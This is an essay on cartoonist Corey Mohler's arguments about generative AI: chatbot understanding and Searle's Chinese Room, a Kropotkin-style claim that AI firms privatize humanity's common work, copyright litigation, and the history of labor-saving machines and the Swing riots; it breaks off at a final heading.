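# Corey Mohler on generative AI, artists' labor and automation under capitalism

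## Corey Mohler, his comics and what he says about chatbots

Corey Mohler is a software engineer in Portland, Oregon, who writes and draws *Existential Comics*, a weekly webcomic whose characters are mostly dead philosophers. Since about 2023 he has written several times about generative AI, software that produces text, images or other media after learning patterns from a large body of existing work. He makes two economic arguments about it. In the note beneath comic 588, he argues that AI companies take private control of work that belongs to everyone. In the note to comic 540, *The Wealth of Dragons*, he argues that labor-saving machines hurt workers because the gains go to owners, something he thinks is "even going on right now with AI". In a few other notes, he discusses what chatbots are and whether they understand anything.

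Mohler has no formal training in philosophy. In a 2015 interview with Rothfeld, *A Webcomic for Your Existential Angst*, he called himself "just an enthusiastic amateur". In *Existential Comics*, a December 2016 interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he said that he reads mostly primary texts and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and that he has "a pretty shallow knowledge on most subjects", which is enough for writing jokes. He started the comic in December 2013, and by July 2014, when the website Critical-Theory interviewed him, it had about 100,000 unique visitors a week. By the December 2016 interview, the site was getting well over a million views a month, and The Panpsycast Philosophy Podcast gave the same figure in October 2018. The magazine Philosophy Now was still printing his strips in its June/July 2026 issue.

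Mohler is openly left-wing. In "The Germans Play Monopoly", the strip that made his name, Karl Marx flips the board. It brought almost a million visitors in a day and overwhelmed his server. In the caption to "Desert Island Economics", one of the strips in Existential Comics' *Rosa Luxemburg*, an entrepreneur asks what the others will do without people like him, and hears that they will probably "receive the product of our labor in full". In February 2020 Mohler discussed the philosopher Simone Weil on Rev Left Radio (2020), a left-wing podcast. In 2018 he tweeted that Elon Musk "makes all his money from government subsidies and contracts" and from exaggerating production. According to Middleton (2018), in *In May, A Portland Comic Creator Got In a Twitter Beef*, the tweet got more than 9,000 likes and a reply from Musk, who argued about which carmakers receive the most subsidies and then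 blocked Mohler.

In the 2016 interview, Mohler made a remark about software that is close to what he later wrote about AI companies. He said he makes the comic entirely with free software, whose code anyone may read, change and share, and publishes the site's code on the same terms. He added that corporations own most software and that its users cannot understand or change what it does. As software runs more of our lives, he said, "we should be conscious of who controls that software".

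### How a strip makes an argument

A typical strip has drawn dialogue, a one-line joke as a caption, and an author's note in which Mohler explains the philosophy in his own voice. In one Existential Comics strip, Marx stands behind the counter of a "communism store" where everything is free. A customer checks that this means everything, takes it all, including the store, and throws Marx out. The sign soon reads "Capitalism store". In the caption, Mohler offers this as an explanation of the Soviet Union's collapse. In the note, he discusses commodity fetishism, Marx's idea that market exchange hides the relationships between the workers who make the goods.

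The dialogue, in which the first greedy customer brings down communism, isn't a reliable guide to Mohler's opinion, because exaggeration is part of his method. He told the Blog of the APA that once you know enough thinkers "you can plug their ideas into a given situation", and that philosophers are funny because they follow ideas to a logical extreme. He told Rothfeld that he writes the notes so that readers can follow references that are sometimes quite obscure, and that a comic reaches people who would find an article on philosophy boring.

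On the site's About page, Mohler warns that the characters in his serious comics "do not represent my views, per se". It therefore makes sense to treat his notes, posts and interviews as his statements, and dialogue and captions as satire that may exaggerate or contradict his views. For example, in Existential Comics' *Philosophy Comedy Club, with Karl Marx*, Marx appears as a stand-up comedian and mocks people who credit a new technology to "the guy who hired people to make it". The line is evidence only of what Mohler finds worth joking about.

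Mohler's notes also need to be read with care, because in many of them he is explaining someone else's views. In the note to Existential Comics' *Anarchy in the UK*, he describes anarchism as William Godwin, Peter Kropotkin and Mikhail Bakunin understood it, as a society without classes or hierarchies of command. Explaining their view doesn't mean he endorses it, though his caption to the strip, "There is nothing more punk rock than mutual aid", suggests some warmth towards it. He also says on the About page that outside ethics he tends to "sympathize with whatever I read last".

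### How a text or image generator is trained

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers collect an enormous amount of text, the training data, and split it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the passage begins "I think, therefore I" and the model gives the real next word, "am", a probability of only 2 percent. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make "am" more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

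The trained model writes by computing the probabilities for the next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It does not need to look anything up in a stored library. The training data remains in the model through its effect on the parameters, although models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for replies that human raters prefer and for correct answers to checkable problems, such as those in mathematics and programming.

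Many image generators use a different method called diffusion. Developers add random speckle to captioned pictures and train the model to predict what they added, given the caption. The trained model can then start with only speckle and remove a little at a time, guided by the user's description, until it has produced a picture. The picture is usually new, but every line in it depends on patterns from pictures that other people made.

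Those people include webcomic artists such as Dorothy Gambrell, who has drawn *Cat and Girl* since 1999. She learned that her work was in a dataset for training the image generator Midjourney and drew a comic about it, "4,000 of My Closest Friends". She discussed it with Hongsdusit (2024) in *What Happens When Your Art Is Used to Train AI*.

### Three notes on chatbots

Mohler numbers his strips and posts about one a week, so their numbers show roughly when they appeared. He wrote under the 500th that he had begun "almost 10 years ago", which puts that strip in mid-2023.

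Comic 497, Existential Comics' *Reverse Turing Test*, is from about May 2023. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a human questioner cannot tell it from a person. Mohler reversed this by asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for questions to test whether he could pass as a machine. It produced five, about disk space, network latency, active processes, temperature and the system time. Mohler gave the disk space as "72 mb", answered "no" when asked to confirm the latency, and for the list of processes wrote "processes not found, BEEP". ChatGPT replied that his answers were "consistent with the characteristics of machine communication" and that he may well have passed. Mohler's last message was "stupid computer lol".

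Mohler published the exchange under his own name, but it is a joke, and he draws no conclusion from it. It is still a fair example of what people found funny about chatbots that year. The chatbot wrote its reply as an assessment, with criteria and a caveat at the end, and passed a man who was imitating a film robot.

He is more serious in the note to Existential Comics 626, *Philosophy vs the Terminator* (about November 2025), where he writes that generative AI is "sort of John Searle's Chinese Room come to life". In that thought experiment, which Searle, an American philosopher, published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes the copies back. The replies read like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of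 them. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for arranging symbols, does not understand the symbols just by running a program.

Mohler contrasts this with functionalism, which he associates with Hilary Putnam. Functionalism holds that anything that performs all the functions of a mind is a mind. Functionalists would say that if what the room does can't be distinguished from what a human brain does, the room as a whole understands Chinese, whether or not the person inside does.

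Mohler leans toward Searle here, but he does not think chatbots have refuted functionalism yet. He believes chatbots understand nothing, so functionalism would be in trouble if one could still do everything a mind does. He writes that they cannot, because they pass simple Turing tests and then "fall apart very quickly under real scrutiny". He attributes these failures to the machines lacking exactly what Searle said they would lack, and adds that human thought is plainly more than a "statistical guess" about the words somebody else would have used.

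The premise about scrutiny has quickly become outdated. In 2026 AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. According to measurements by the evaluation group METR, the best models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person several hours or more.

A proof that passes a line-by-line check has survived about as much scrutiny as there is, so "fall apart very quickly" no longer holds as a general description of these systems. Mohler probably had in mind something closer to a long conversation with a hostile examiner, and the mathematics does not settle how they would do there. It still makes his position harder to defend, because the closer machines come to doing everything a mind does, the less easily he can allow that functionalism may be true and remain confident that they understand nothing. Searle does not have this problem, because he assumes from the start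 that his room answers perfectly and still denies that it understands.

The phrase about a statistical guess is also only partly right. It fits the first stage of training, in which the model predicts what people wrote. It fits the later stages less well, because a model rewarded for correct answers learns more than what somebody would probably have said. This doesn't weaken his economic arguments, which depend on who owns the machines and who did the work behind them, and a more capable machine arguably makes those arguments stronger.

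About four months later, in the note to Existential Comics 644, *Intelligent Life of Earth*, Mohler wrote that people talk too much about whether chatbots think like humans and too little about "how much humans actually think like A.I. chatbots". He argued that most people, including himself and his readers, get their knowledge most of the time by repeating what others have said, and that the more often they hear something, the truer it seems. As evidence, he pointed out that you can predict a person's ideas very well from where and when they lived.

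Mohler then says that some people, whom he does not name, have lately spent a great deal of money and effort "buying up social media sites" to get certain things repeated more often, and so "to train us like they train A.I. chatbots". He proposes that people use consciousness, the one thing they have and machines lack, to ask where their ideas came from and whether they really understand them. He calls this a philosopher's work and says that ideally everyone would do a little of it. The line "Socrates must never die", from Existential Comics' earlier *500th Comic*, expresses the same conviction.

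Psychologists have found something like the mechanism Mohler describes. In the illusory truth effect, people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have met it before. Mohler's claim that most people believe whatever they hear often enough is much stronger, and he offers no evidence for it or for his account of what the buyers want.

The two notes are also a little hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, Mohler holds that human minds clearly do something other than statistical guessing, while in the later one he holds that they can but seldom do. He could consistently reply that consciousness is a capacity people have but mostly don't use. But if ordinary human talk mostly goes on without understanding, then talk is a poor guide to who or what understands, and a chatbot's mistakes in conversation are weaker evidence than the earlier note's argument requires.

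### Images, copying and pay

Mohler's published argument is more about ownership and labor than about how AI images look. In his note to comic 588, which the blogger marco quotes at length in *Labor theory of value > subjective theory of value*, Mohler lists "creating art" with writing text and producing knowledge among the human work that went into training OpenAI's model. He does not discuss in the note whether the pictures are any good.

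Mohler also doesn't seem to mind copying in itself. His About page lets people put a strip on their own website if they link back and give proper credit; for print, he asks only for an email. Much of his income from the comic comes from voluntary support, which fits this attitude. In Parka Blogs' *IMFA #8*, an interview about the fan-funding site Patreon, he described marking the comic's first anniversary with a strip on why readers should support him and art in general. About 80,000 people read it, and roughly one in 200 signed up. At the time of the interview he had more than 440 patrons, who brought in a bit more than advertising did. In the tenth-anniversary strip of Existential Comics, he thanked his patrons and said he would probably have quit long before without their money.

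Mohler does not say so, but it is fair to infer that an artist who gives his strips away and lives partly on goodwill has less to fear from copying than an illustrator who sells individual pictures. He asks for credit and a link when people reuse his work, and pictures generated by a model trained on millions of drawings ordinarily come with neither.

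## The claim that AI companies take work that belongs to everyone

Comic 588, "Resident Philosopher for AI Ethics", was online by February 2025. In it, an AI company has hired a philosopher to advise it on ethics. The philosopher says that the company's business is to take control of the free exchange of information for its own gain, and produces a chart. The blue part shows what the company built on open-source technology, science and "stolen data". The red part is what the company created, which nobody can see "because it is so small". The philosopher says the only ethical thing left to do is to destroy the company, open-source everything and hand control "directly to the people".

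That is a character talking. Mohler's own argument is in the author's note, which marco quotes, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Farmland, crops, livestock and technology come to us from the work of billions of people over tens of thousands of years.
2. That work belongs to all of us.
3. Free software such as Linux, together with the science behind the hardware, makes up 99.9999 percent of the work needed to create something like OpenAI.
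4. The company also trains its model on billions of hours of other people's writing, knowledge and art.
5. The company adds a small amount of money, takes control of the output and uses it only for private gain.

Mohler concludes that the company has taken private control of something that belongs to everyone. The word "stolen" is the character's. In the passage on training, Mohler himself writes that companies "train their model off" people's work and then "seize control of the output".

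### Kropotkin's inheritance

Mohler credits the idea to Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist who published *The Conquest of Bread* in 1892. In its opening chapter, *Our Riches*, Kropotkin describes a Europe that earlier generations made habitable by draining marshes, terracing hillsides and breeding food crops from plants nobody could eat. He thinks ideas have the same kind of history. Every machine contains small improvements by "nameless workers", and inventors could invent only because other people fed and clothed them. James Watt needed the skilled workmen he found at Soho, in Birmingham, to build his steam engine. Kropotkin asks by what right anyone can take "the least morsel of this immense whole" and call it his own.

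In practice, a few people own nearly all of it. Kropotkin writes that if the descendants of the man who built the first lace-making machine claimed their rights in a Nottingham lace factory, they would hear "Hands off!" To use a machine that his grandfather helped to perfect, a worker must give up half or two-thirds of what he makes on it. Kropotkin's idea of a common inheritance is that the means of production (the machines, land and other assets needed to produce goods) are the collective work of humanity, so the product should belong to everyone as well.

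Kropotkin was an anarchist communist, not a Marxist. He wanted common ownership without a state, and wrote that "Anarchy leads to Communism, and Communism to Anarchy". According to Standard Ebooks' description of *The Conquest of Bread*, he wrote the book after anarchists and Marxists had split in the First International, an association of left-wing radicals. The distinction is easy to lose here because Marco's title presents the comic as a point in favor of the labor theory of value, which holds that goods exchange in proportion to the labor needed to make them. Marx adopted that theory from the economist David Ricardo, and Kropotkin criticized Marx for holding it.

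Kropotkin's argument doesn't apply to software quite as well as Mohler suggests. Most of Kropotkin's examples are fields, mines and railways, and an owner who fences a field keeps everyone else out of it. A company that runs Linux on its servers doesn't stop anyone else from using Linux, and the programmers who wrote it chose a license that allows commercial use. John Locke, who gave the classic defense of private property in the seventeenth century, thought that people could come to own what they had worked on if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A company's use of free software seems to meet that condition easily. The finished model and the computers that run it are more like Kropotkin's fenced field.

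### One part in a million

If 99.9999 percent of the work belongs to everyone, the company's share is one millionth. Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. A millionth of that is $1.25 million, and the same investors had just put in $11 billion, 8,800 times as much.

Mohler seems to mean "almost nothing" by the figure, which is probably not a calculation. He also seems to mean this earlier in the note, where he uses the same proportion for a capitalist who patents "the last 0.0001%" of an improvement to some contraption.

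Mohler's figure of a millionth, taken literally, depends on how far back one counts. Suppose that a company's staff spend 10 million hours on a model, about what 5,000 people work in a year. Mohler speaks of billions of hours of free software and billions more of writing and art. If those total 10 billion hours, the company did about a thousandth of the work, a thousand times more than he allows. For its share to fall to a millionth, the inherited work has to total 10 trillion hours. It does if one includes farmers, miners and teachers, since the world's workers put in several trillion hours every year. But by that count, everyone's share of what they make is tiny, including Mohler's share of his comic strips, which he draws in Gimp, a free image editor, and fills with ideas that other people thought up, translated and taught.

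A deeper problem is that each party's share of the work doesn't determine its share of the value. Imagine a product worth $100 that needs both an inherited technology and a company's finishing work, and is worth nothing if either is missing. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide such a total in game theory, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Here it gives the inheritance and the company $50 each, whether the company worked for an hour or a century. Kropotkin himself describes an invention that can't have taken long. A boy who got tired of pulling the rope that opened a steam engine's valve tied it to a lever, and so invented the automatic valve.

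Competition between AI companies changes the calculation. Every company that builds a chatbot can use Linux and published science, so this inheritance doesn't explain why one chatbot sells better than another. A company can reasonably credit its lead over its rivals to what they don't share, such as engineering, private data, chips and money, but it can't credit the whole value of its product to these. If four companies could each have done the finishing work equally well, none of them was indispensable, and the Shapley value assigns $80 to the inheritance and $5 to each company. This is much closer to Mohler's chart, though it still doesn't count hours of work. Competition also tends to lower prices, which passes some of the inheritance on to users, so Mohler goes too far when he says that the gain is exclusively private.

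A company's valuation depends on the profits investors expect it to make. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, two investors told Reuters. Mohler's one-millionth share fell from $1.5 million to $1.25 million during the negotiations, although the amount of past work had not changed.

Kropotkin would have rejected the percentage outright. In a later chapter, on the "collectivist wages system", he argues against socialists who wanted to abolish private property but still pay people by the hour, with notes they could exchange for goods. He describes a man in a coal mine who raises and lowers the cage with a lever for eight or ten hours straight, and who can wreck the machine and kill people if his attention lapses. Kropotkin asks whether this man is the most useful person in the mine, or whether it is the boy who signals to him from below, the miner at the bottom who may die in an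 explosion, or the engineer who finds the coal. He adds that the coal is also the work of the people who built the railway and grew the miners' food. He concludes that nobody can separate one person's work from another's, and that measuring it by results or by hours "leads us to absurdity".

Kropotkin's case for common ownership therefore doesn't depend on a big number. He argues that everyone needs the wealth, everyone has worked for it as far as they could, and nobody can calculate each person's share. Mohler could drop the 99.9999 percent figure and keep the rest of his argument. But if nobody can measure contributions, nobody can show from contributions alone that OpenAI's owners receive more than they put in. Kropotkin avoids this problem by putting people's needs ahead of their work, a moral principle that someone could reject while accepting his whole history of technology.

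### Consent and ownership

Artists complain that companies used their work without asking or paying and, separately, that a private company owns the resulting model. OpenAI could resolve the first complaint by buying a license from every illustrator whose pictures it used, but it would still own the model. If it instead gave the model to the public, that would resolve the second complaint, but the illustrators would still have had no say in how their work was used.

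Mohler's note is mostly about ownership, and the principle behind it is awkward for an artist who wants to keep their work out of AI training data. Kropotkin counts every thought and invention as "common property", and he lists poets among the people whose labor produced the modern world. If a drawing belongs to everyone, the person who drew it has no special right to withhold it. The right to refuse is a form of private property in knowledge, which Kropotkin wanted to abolish.

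Dorothy Gambrell's response to finding her work in the Midjourney dataset combined these complaints. She told Hongsdusit that she found out after somebody posted a link to a court document and tagged "a bunch of old time webcomics people". She doubted that anyone had picked her for her style, since early web cartoonists had put a lot of pictures online for free for years. She was bothered partly by the loss of control, because putting anything online now seemed to mean giving it up. But she also objected that people who were already wealthy could make money from everyone's communication, and she spoke of AI taking "what we've made – all of us", which is very close to Mohler's view. A license fee would have met only part of her objection, and probably a small part, since she said she had never made much money from her style.

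The two cartoonists' publishing terms suggest a way to hold both views. Mohler asks for credit and a link when people repost his strips, and he offers translators his original files if they email him first. The excerpt from Gambrell's comic in the interview carries a Creative Commons license, a standard public permission, that requires credit, forbids commercial use and requires people who adapt the work to share the result on the same terms. Terms like hers let people use the work for free as long as they keep it free for others. A company that trains on the work and then charges for the model breaks that bargain, and an artist can object to this without claiming that nobody may ever copy a drawing. This argument is an inference from how the two publish, and it has a legal weakness. If training needs no permission, the license's conditions don't apply to it.

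### Study, investment and risk

AI companies and their defenders often compare training to human study. An art student can learn from ten thousand pictures and later sell paintings without owing anyone a fee. They argue that a model does much the same when it picks up general patterns from pictures.

The comparison is partly right, because any one picture mainly makes a slight adjustment to a model's parameters. But a company can own a model, copy it overnight and rent it to a million customers, which nobody can do with an art student. Two federal judges in California disagreed about this within days of each other in June 2025. William Alsup compared writers' fear of competition from AI to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria thought that teaching children was nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works.

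The reply that training is like study is weaker against Mohler than it looks. He can agree that people should learn freely from one another's work, since that is practically his first premise. He asks why AI companies don't allow the same freedom with what they make. OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, have barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

The other common reply is that companies risk losing the large sums they invest. Mohler calls the sum "a small amount of money", which is hard to defend when one part of one funding round comes to $11 billion. He may mean that it is small beside the inherited work. Ten billion hours at $20 an hour would cost $200 billion. Even so, somebody had to pay for the chips and electricity before anyone knew whether the model would work, and inherited work such as Linux doesn't cover those costs.

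Kropotkin argued that such money gets its power from other people's poverty. In a passage on expropriation in Anarchy Archives, an online collection of anarchist writing, he imagines a citizen who starts a factory. Banks lend him another £20,000, and the total lets him employ five hundred people. They accept half a crown a day to make goods that sell for a crown or more, because their children are hungry. This is a poor description of OpenAI's engineers, who are among the best-paid employees in the world. It also leaves open who would pay for an expensive experiment if nobody could own the result. Governments could, as they have for a great deal of basic science, but Kropotkin opposed government too. The investment reply does justify some return to the people who took the risk, but it doesn't establish how large that return should be or why it should include lasting control of the model.

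### What the courts have decided

Copyright law deals with consent and pay. It gives the public no claim to a model that public knowledge helped to produce, so even a complete victory for artists in court would not address Mohler's main complaint.

The best-known American case is Bartz v. Anthropic, which three authors brought in 2024 over the training of the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate sites. The company settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Another judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed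 91 percent of the books. She rejected arguments that the sum was too small, Reuters reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), which described the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys and scans one copy of each book owes the author nothing more for training.

Chhabria also ruled for the AI company in Kadrey v. Meta, but largely because the authors had brought too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal. In New York, OpenAI has asked a judge to rule in its favor without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief for the other side that neither Bartz nor Kadrey should guide the court and that a working market in training licenses already exists.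 In the music publishers' suit over song lyrics, a California judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing, as Law360 reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Visual artists have waited longest, since January 2023, when they filed Andersen v. Stability AI, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Gambrell found her name in a list filed in that case. The judge has now moved the hearing on whether it can proceed as a class action, and whether either side can win without a trial, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In a separate suit over about 104,000 car photographs, three of the same companies argue that training was fair use and that the generated images copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt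 move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, which has tried to narrow the case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a Los Angeles 3D artist's claim that Meta had stripped copyright information from art before training on it, but left the artist room to try again.

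The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London as well. During the trial, it dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. The court found for Getty only on a narrow trademark point about watermarks. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

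"Stolen data" is therefore a fair, if blunt, description of the pirated books. As a legal description of training in general, it goes beyond what these courts have held, and American courts have barely begun to consider cases about pictures. If copyright owners win, AI companies will probably have to buy more licenses. That would benefit Disney and the AI companies that can afford the licenses. It would also make knowledge more privately owned, which is the opposite of what Mohler is asking for.

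### Whether open models would be enough

The philosopher in the strip wants the company to "open-source everything". The nearest thing in practice is an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone may download and run. OpenAI released two in August 2025. People can use and alter them without paying OpenAI, and could keep doing so if the company closed. That meets part of Mohler's objection to private control. But OpenAI did not release the training data, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the models or find out whose work went into them.

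Running a large model also takes expensive computers. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Data center chips commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and they have typically sold for tens of thousands of dollars each. Smaller models run on a laptop, but to use the large ones, most people have to rent time from whoever owns a data center. Training the next model takes far more computing power than running the present one. A free download is a bit like having the plans for Kropotkin's lace machine while someone else owns the factory.

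Making a model open does not solve the problem of consent, and can make matters worse. Stability AI published the parameters of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, which brought it closer to the philosopher's demand than OpenAI was at the time. The artists and Getty still sued it. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, even if an artist objects or a user does harm with it.

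Kropotkin would presumably have taken over the data centers too, and not wanted a government to run them. He criticized the collectivists for leaving land and factories to the state and for keeping parliaments. The philosopher's word "directly" suggests the same view. But people who owned a data center in common would still have to decide who gets to use the chips, what to train on them, and whether an illustrator can refuse to let their work be used.

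## Why machines that save labor can leave workers poorer

Mohler's other economic argument is about who benefits once a machine is running, regardless of who did the work behind it. He makes it in the note to Existential Comics 540, *The Wealth of Dragons*, which he posted in about March 2024, judging by its number.

Mohler starts with the threshing machine. Farm laborers used to beat grain with flails "for hours and hours" to get the seeds out, and he thinks the machine that replaced them may have been the biggest jump in productive capacity in history. It also put so many people out of work that they rioted. Mohler considers the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, rational people who saw that something was wrong with a society in which a more efficient machine made workers poor and even hungry. He argues that people who do back-breaking work ought to be the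 happiest to see a machine take it over, but they simply lose their jobs "because all efficiency gains go to the owners". He thinks AI is now having the same effect on workers.

Mohler objects to an arrangement in which one person owns the threshing machine and another loses their livelihood to it, not to the machine itself. He doesn't say in the note who should own it instead, but one can fairly infer that the same machine could have shortened the laborers' working days under different owners.

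Some of Mohler's history needs correcting. Threshing machines multiplied a worker's output by about five when driven by horses and ten when driven by water. Productivity rose far more in cotton spinning, where the labor needed for 100 pounds of cotton fell from over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 in the 1790s. In Nottinghamshire, where the Luddite movement began, workers broke stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine invented more than 200 years earlier, in disputes over pay and shoddy goods. The Luddites' anger was not mostly about cotton looms. This helps Mohler's case, since the workers who broke stocking frames were hardly objecting to new technology.

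The dragon in the strip is based on Adam Smith. In the caption, it offers to move capital from the "unproductive landed gentry class" to industrialists, which "mostly involves getting rid of people like you". Mohler explains in the note that feudal lords spent their money largely on luxuries, while capitalists spent much of theirs on improving their factories, which made society steadily richer. He therefore treats owners' profits as useful, at least early on, which is in slight tension with his complaint that owners keep the gains.

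About ten weeks later, he returned to the complaint in Existential Comics' *Freedom From Struggle*, comic 550. He asks in the caption what the point of industrializing was if somebody else was going to get the benefits. In the note, he describes a Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave who lived for years with serious injuries, evidently because others looked after him. Mohler finds it hard to imagine explaining to the Neanderthal that people still go hungry even though we can now feed everyone. He then supposes that the Neanderthal would love a Nintendo Switch, "so it's really a wash".

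### Ten threshers and a machine

In an invented example, ten threshers each work 60 hours a week for 10 shillings, so a farmer pays 100 shillings for 600 hours. A shilling is 12 pence, so they earn 2 pence an hour. Then someone offers the farmer a machine that costs 20 shillings a week, including repairs, and halves the hours needed.

If the farmer owns the machine, he keeps five threshers working full time. He pays them 50 shillings and spends 20 on the machine, so he saves 30 shillings a week. The other five threshers have no income.

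If the ten threshers own the machine and still receive 100 shillings for the job, they have 80 left after paying for it. Each gets 8 shillings for 30 hours, so hourly pay rises from 2 pence to 3.2. Each takes home 2 shillings less than before, which could be serious for a family near hunger. But 12 hours of other work at the old rate would make up the difference, and each thresher would still work 18 fewer hours a week than before.

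The machine is equally productive in both cases. It saves 300 hours of work, worth 50 shillings at the old rate, and costs 20 shillings, so whoever owns it gains 30 shillings.

But the threshers keep their gain only if the price of threshing stays at 100 shillings. If other crews with machines offer to do the job for 70, the ten will have to match them. They will then have 50 shillings to divide, or 5 each, which is 2 pence an hour again. The gain will go to the farmer or to people who buy bread. So it isn't enough for each group of workers to own a machine and compete with the others. Kropotkin's common inheritance avoids this problem by making everyone an owner, including the people who buy bread.

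### Marx on machines and the unemployed

Mohler relies on a distinction that Marx draws in *Capital Volume One*. Marx writes that machinery "considered alone" shortens working hours and lightens work, but that in the service of capital it lengthens the hours and intensifies the work. An owner who has paid for an expensive machine wants to run it for as many hours as possible before it wears out or a better one appears.

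Marx complains that economists treat anyone who criticizes this use of machines as an enemy of machines. He compares these economists to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, and imagines Sikes defending himself to a jury. Sikes admits that a traveling salesman's throat has been cut, but he blames the knife and asks whether the jury would abolish knives, which are useful in surgery and at dinner.

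Marx is harder on the Luddites than Mohler, who thinks they saw that the fault lay in how society was organized. Marx thinks workers needed "both time and experience" to learn to attack the way owners used machines rather than the machines themselves.

He also disputes what he calls the theory of compensation, the claim that a machine which displaces workers necessarily frees enough capital to employ them again. In one example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 men at £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 and spends the £1,500 saved on machinery. That money is now tied up in the machinery, so none of it is left to hire anyone. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would pay about 16 of the 50, or fewer, since they would need tools and materials too.

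In a later chapter of *Capital*, Marx describes how dismissed workers can push down wages. They join what he calls the industrial reserve army, the people who are unemployed or half-employed and available for hire. In the threshing example, the five who lost their jobs might go to the next farm and offer to work for 8 shillings. The threshers there would have to accept less pay or risk losing their jobs, even if their farm had no machine. They might also work longer hours to keep their jobs, and then the farmer would need even fewer people.

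Marx expected the pressure to continue because owners would keep shifting their spending from wages to equipment. If wages fall from half of all capital to an eighth, total capital has to quadruple to keep the wage bill the same. He accepted that capital might grow that fast, or faster, and that factory employment could therefore rise. But he thought each round of growth would bring new machines and new dismissals.

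### Cheaper goods and new work

The standard economic reply is that the money saved doesn't disappear. In the threshing example, wages fell by 50 shillings a week, and 20 of those shillings went to the people who make and run the machine. The farmer kept the other 30 and will spend or invest it. If competition forces him to sell his grain more cheaply, his customers will have that money to spend on something else. The full 50 shillings is still enough to pay five people 10 shillings each.

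In Existential Comics' *Potluck Economics*, Mohler explains Smith's view that prices move labor to where people want it, for example from wheat to sugar when there is too much wheat. He doesn't discuss there what happens to workers replaced by machines.

Marx accepted part of the reply. If power looms make four times as much cloth, somebody has to produce four times as much cotton. He also listed the new industries of gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, which employed 94,145 people in England and Wales according to the 1861 census. He was more struck by the 1,208,648 servants, 206 more than all the workers in textile factories and mines combined, and considered this a miserable result of so much progress.

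The reply shows that a labor-saving machine need not reduce the total number of jobs, but not that the five dismissed threshers will get the new ones. Some of the 50 shillings will become somebody's profit or rent, and the jobs the rest pays for may be in a distant town, require a different skill or come years later. The effect on jobs also depends on how much more of the product people buy when it gets cheaper. The farmer would need all ten threshers again only if he threshed twice as much grain, and people don't eat twice as much bread because it has become a little cheaper, though they did buy many times more cotton cloth when its price fell.

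### The Swing riots

England's threshers rioted in 1830, about fifteen years after the Luddites, in the name of an imaginary leader called Captain Swing. There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and crowds attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Bad harvests and news of revolutions abroad also contributed to the riots. To estimate how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for threshing machines and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

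Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would make this comparison misleading. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades. By this method, each extra machine led to more than six additional riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The average parish had 0.3 riots, so the larger number is hard to take literally. It probably reflects how many machines are missing from the records, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where crowds attacked threshing machines had advertised one.

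Threshing machines hurt rural laborers because threshing had provided up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. But their average for all parishes is 12.8 percent, so these two figures probably measure the rise from summer to winter. Summer unemployment was about the same with or without machines.

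Caprettini and Voth also make two comparisons that they call suggestive. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town. This is what the economists' reply would predict, since people there could find other work. The link was stronger where landlords had enclosed more of the common land, on which laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Laborers who had lost that land depended more on wages. That fits Mohler's view that ownership matters, though the property here was pasture rather than the machines.

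### Weavers and wages

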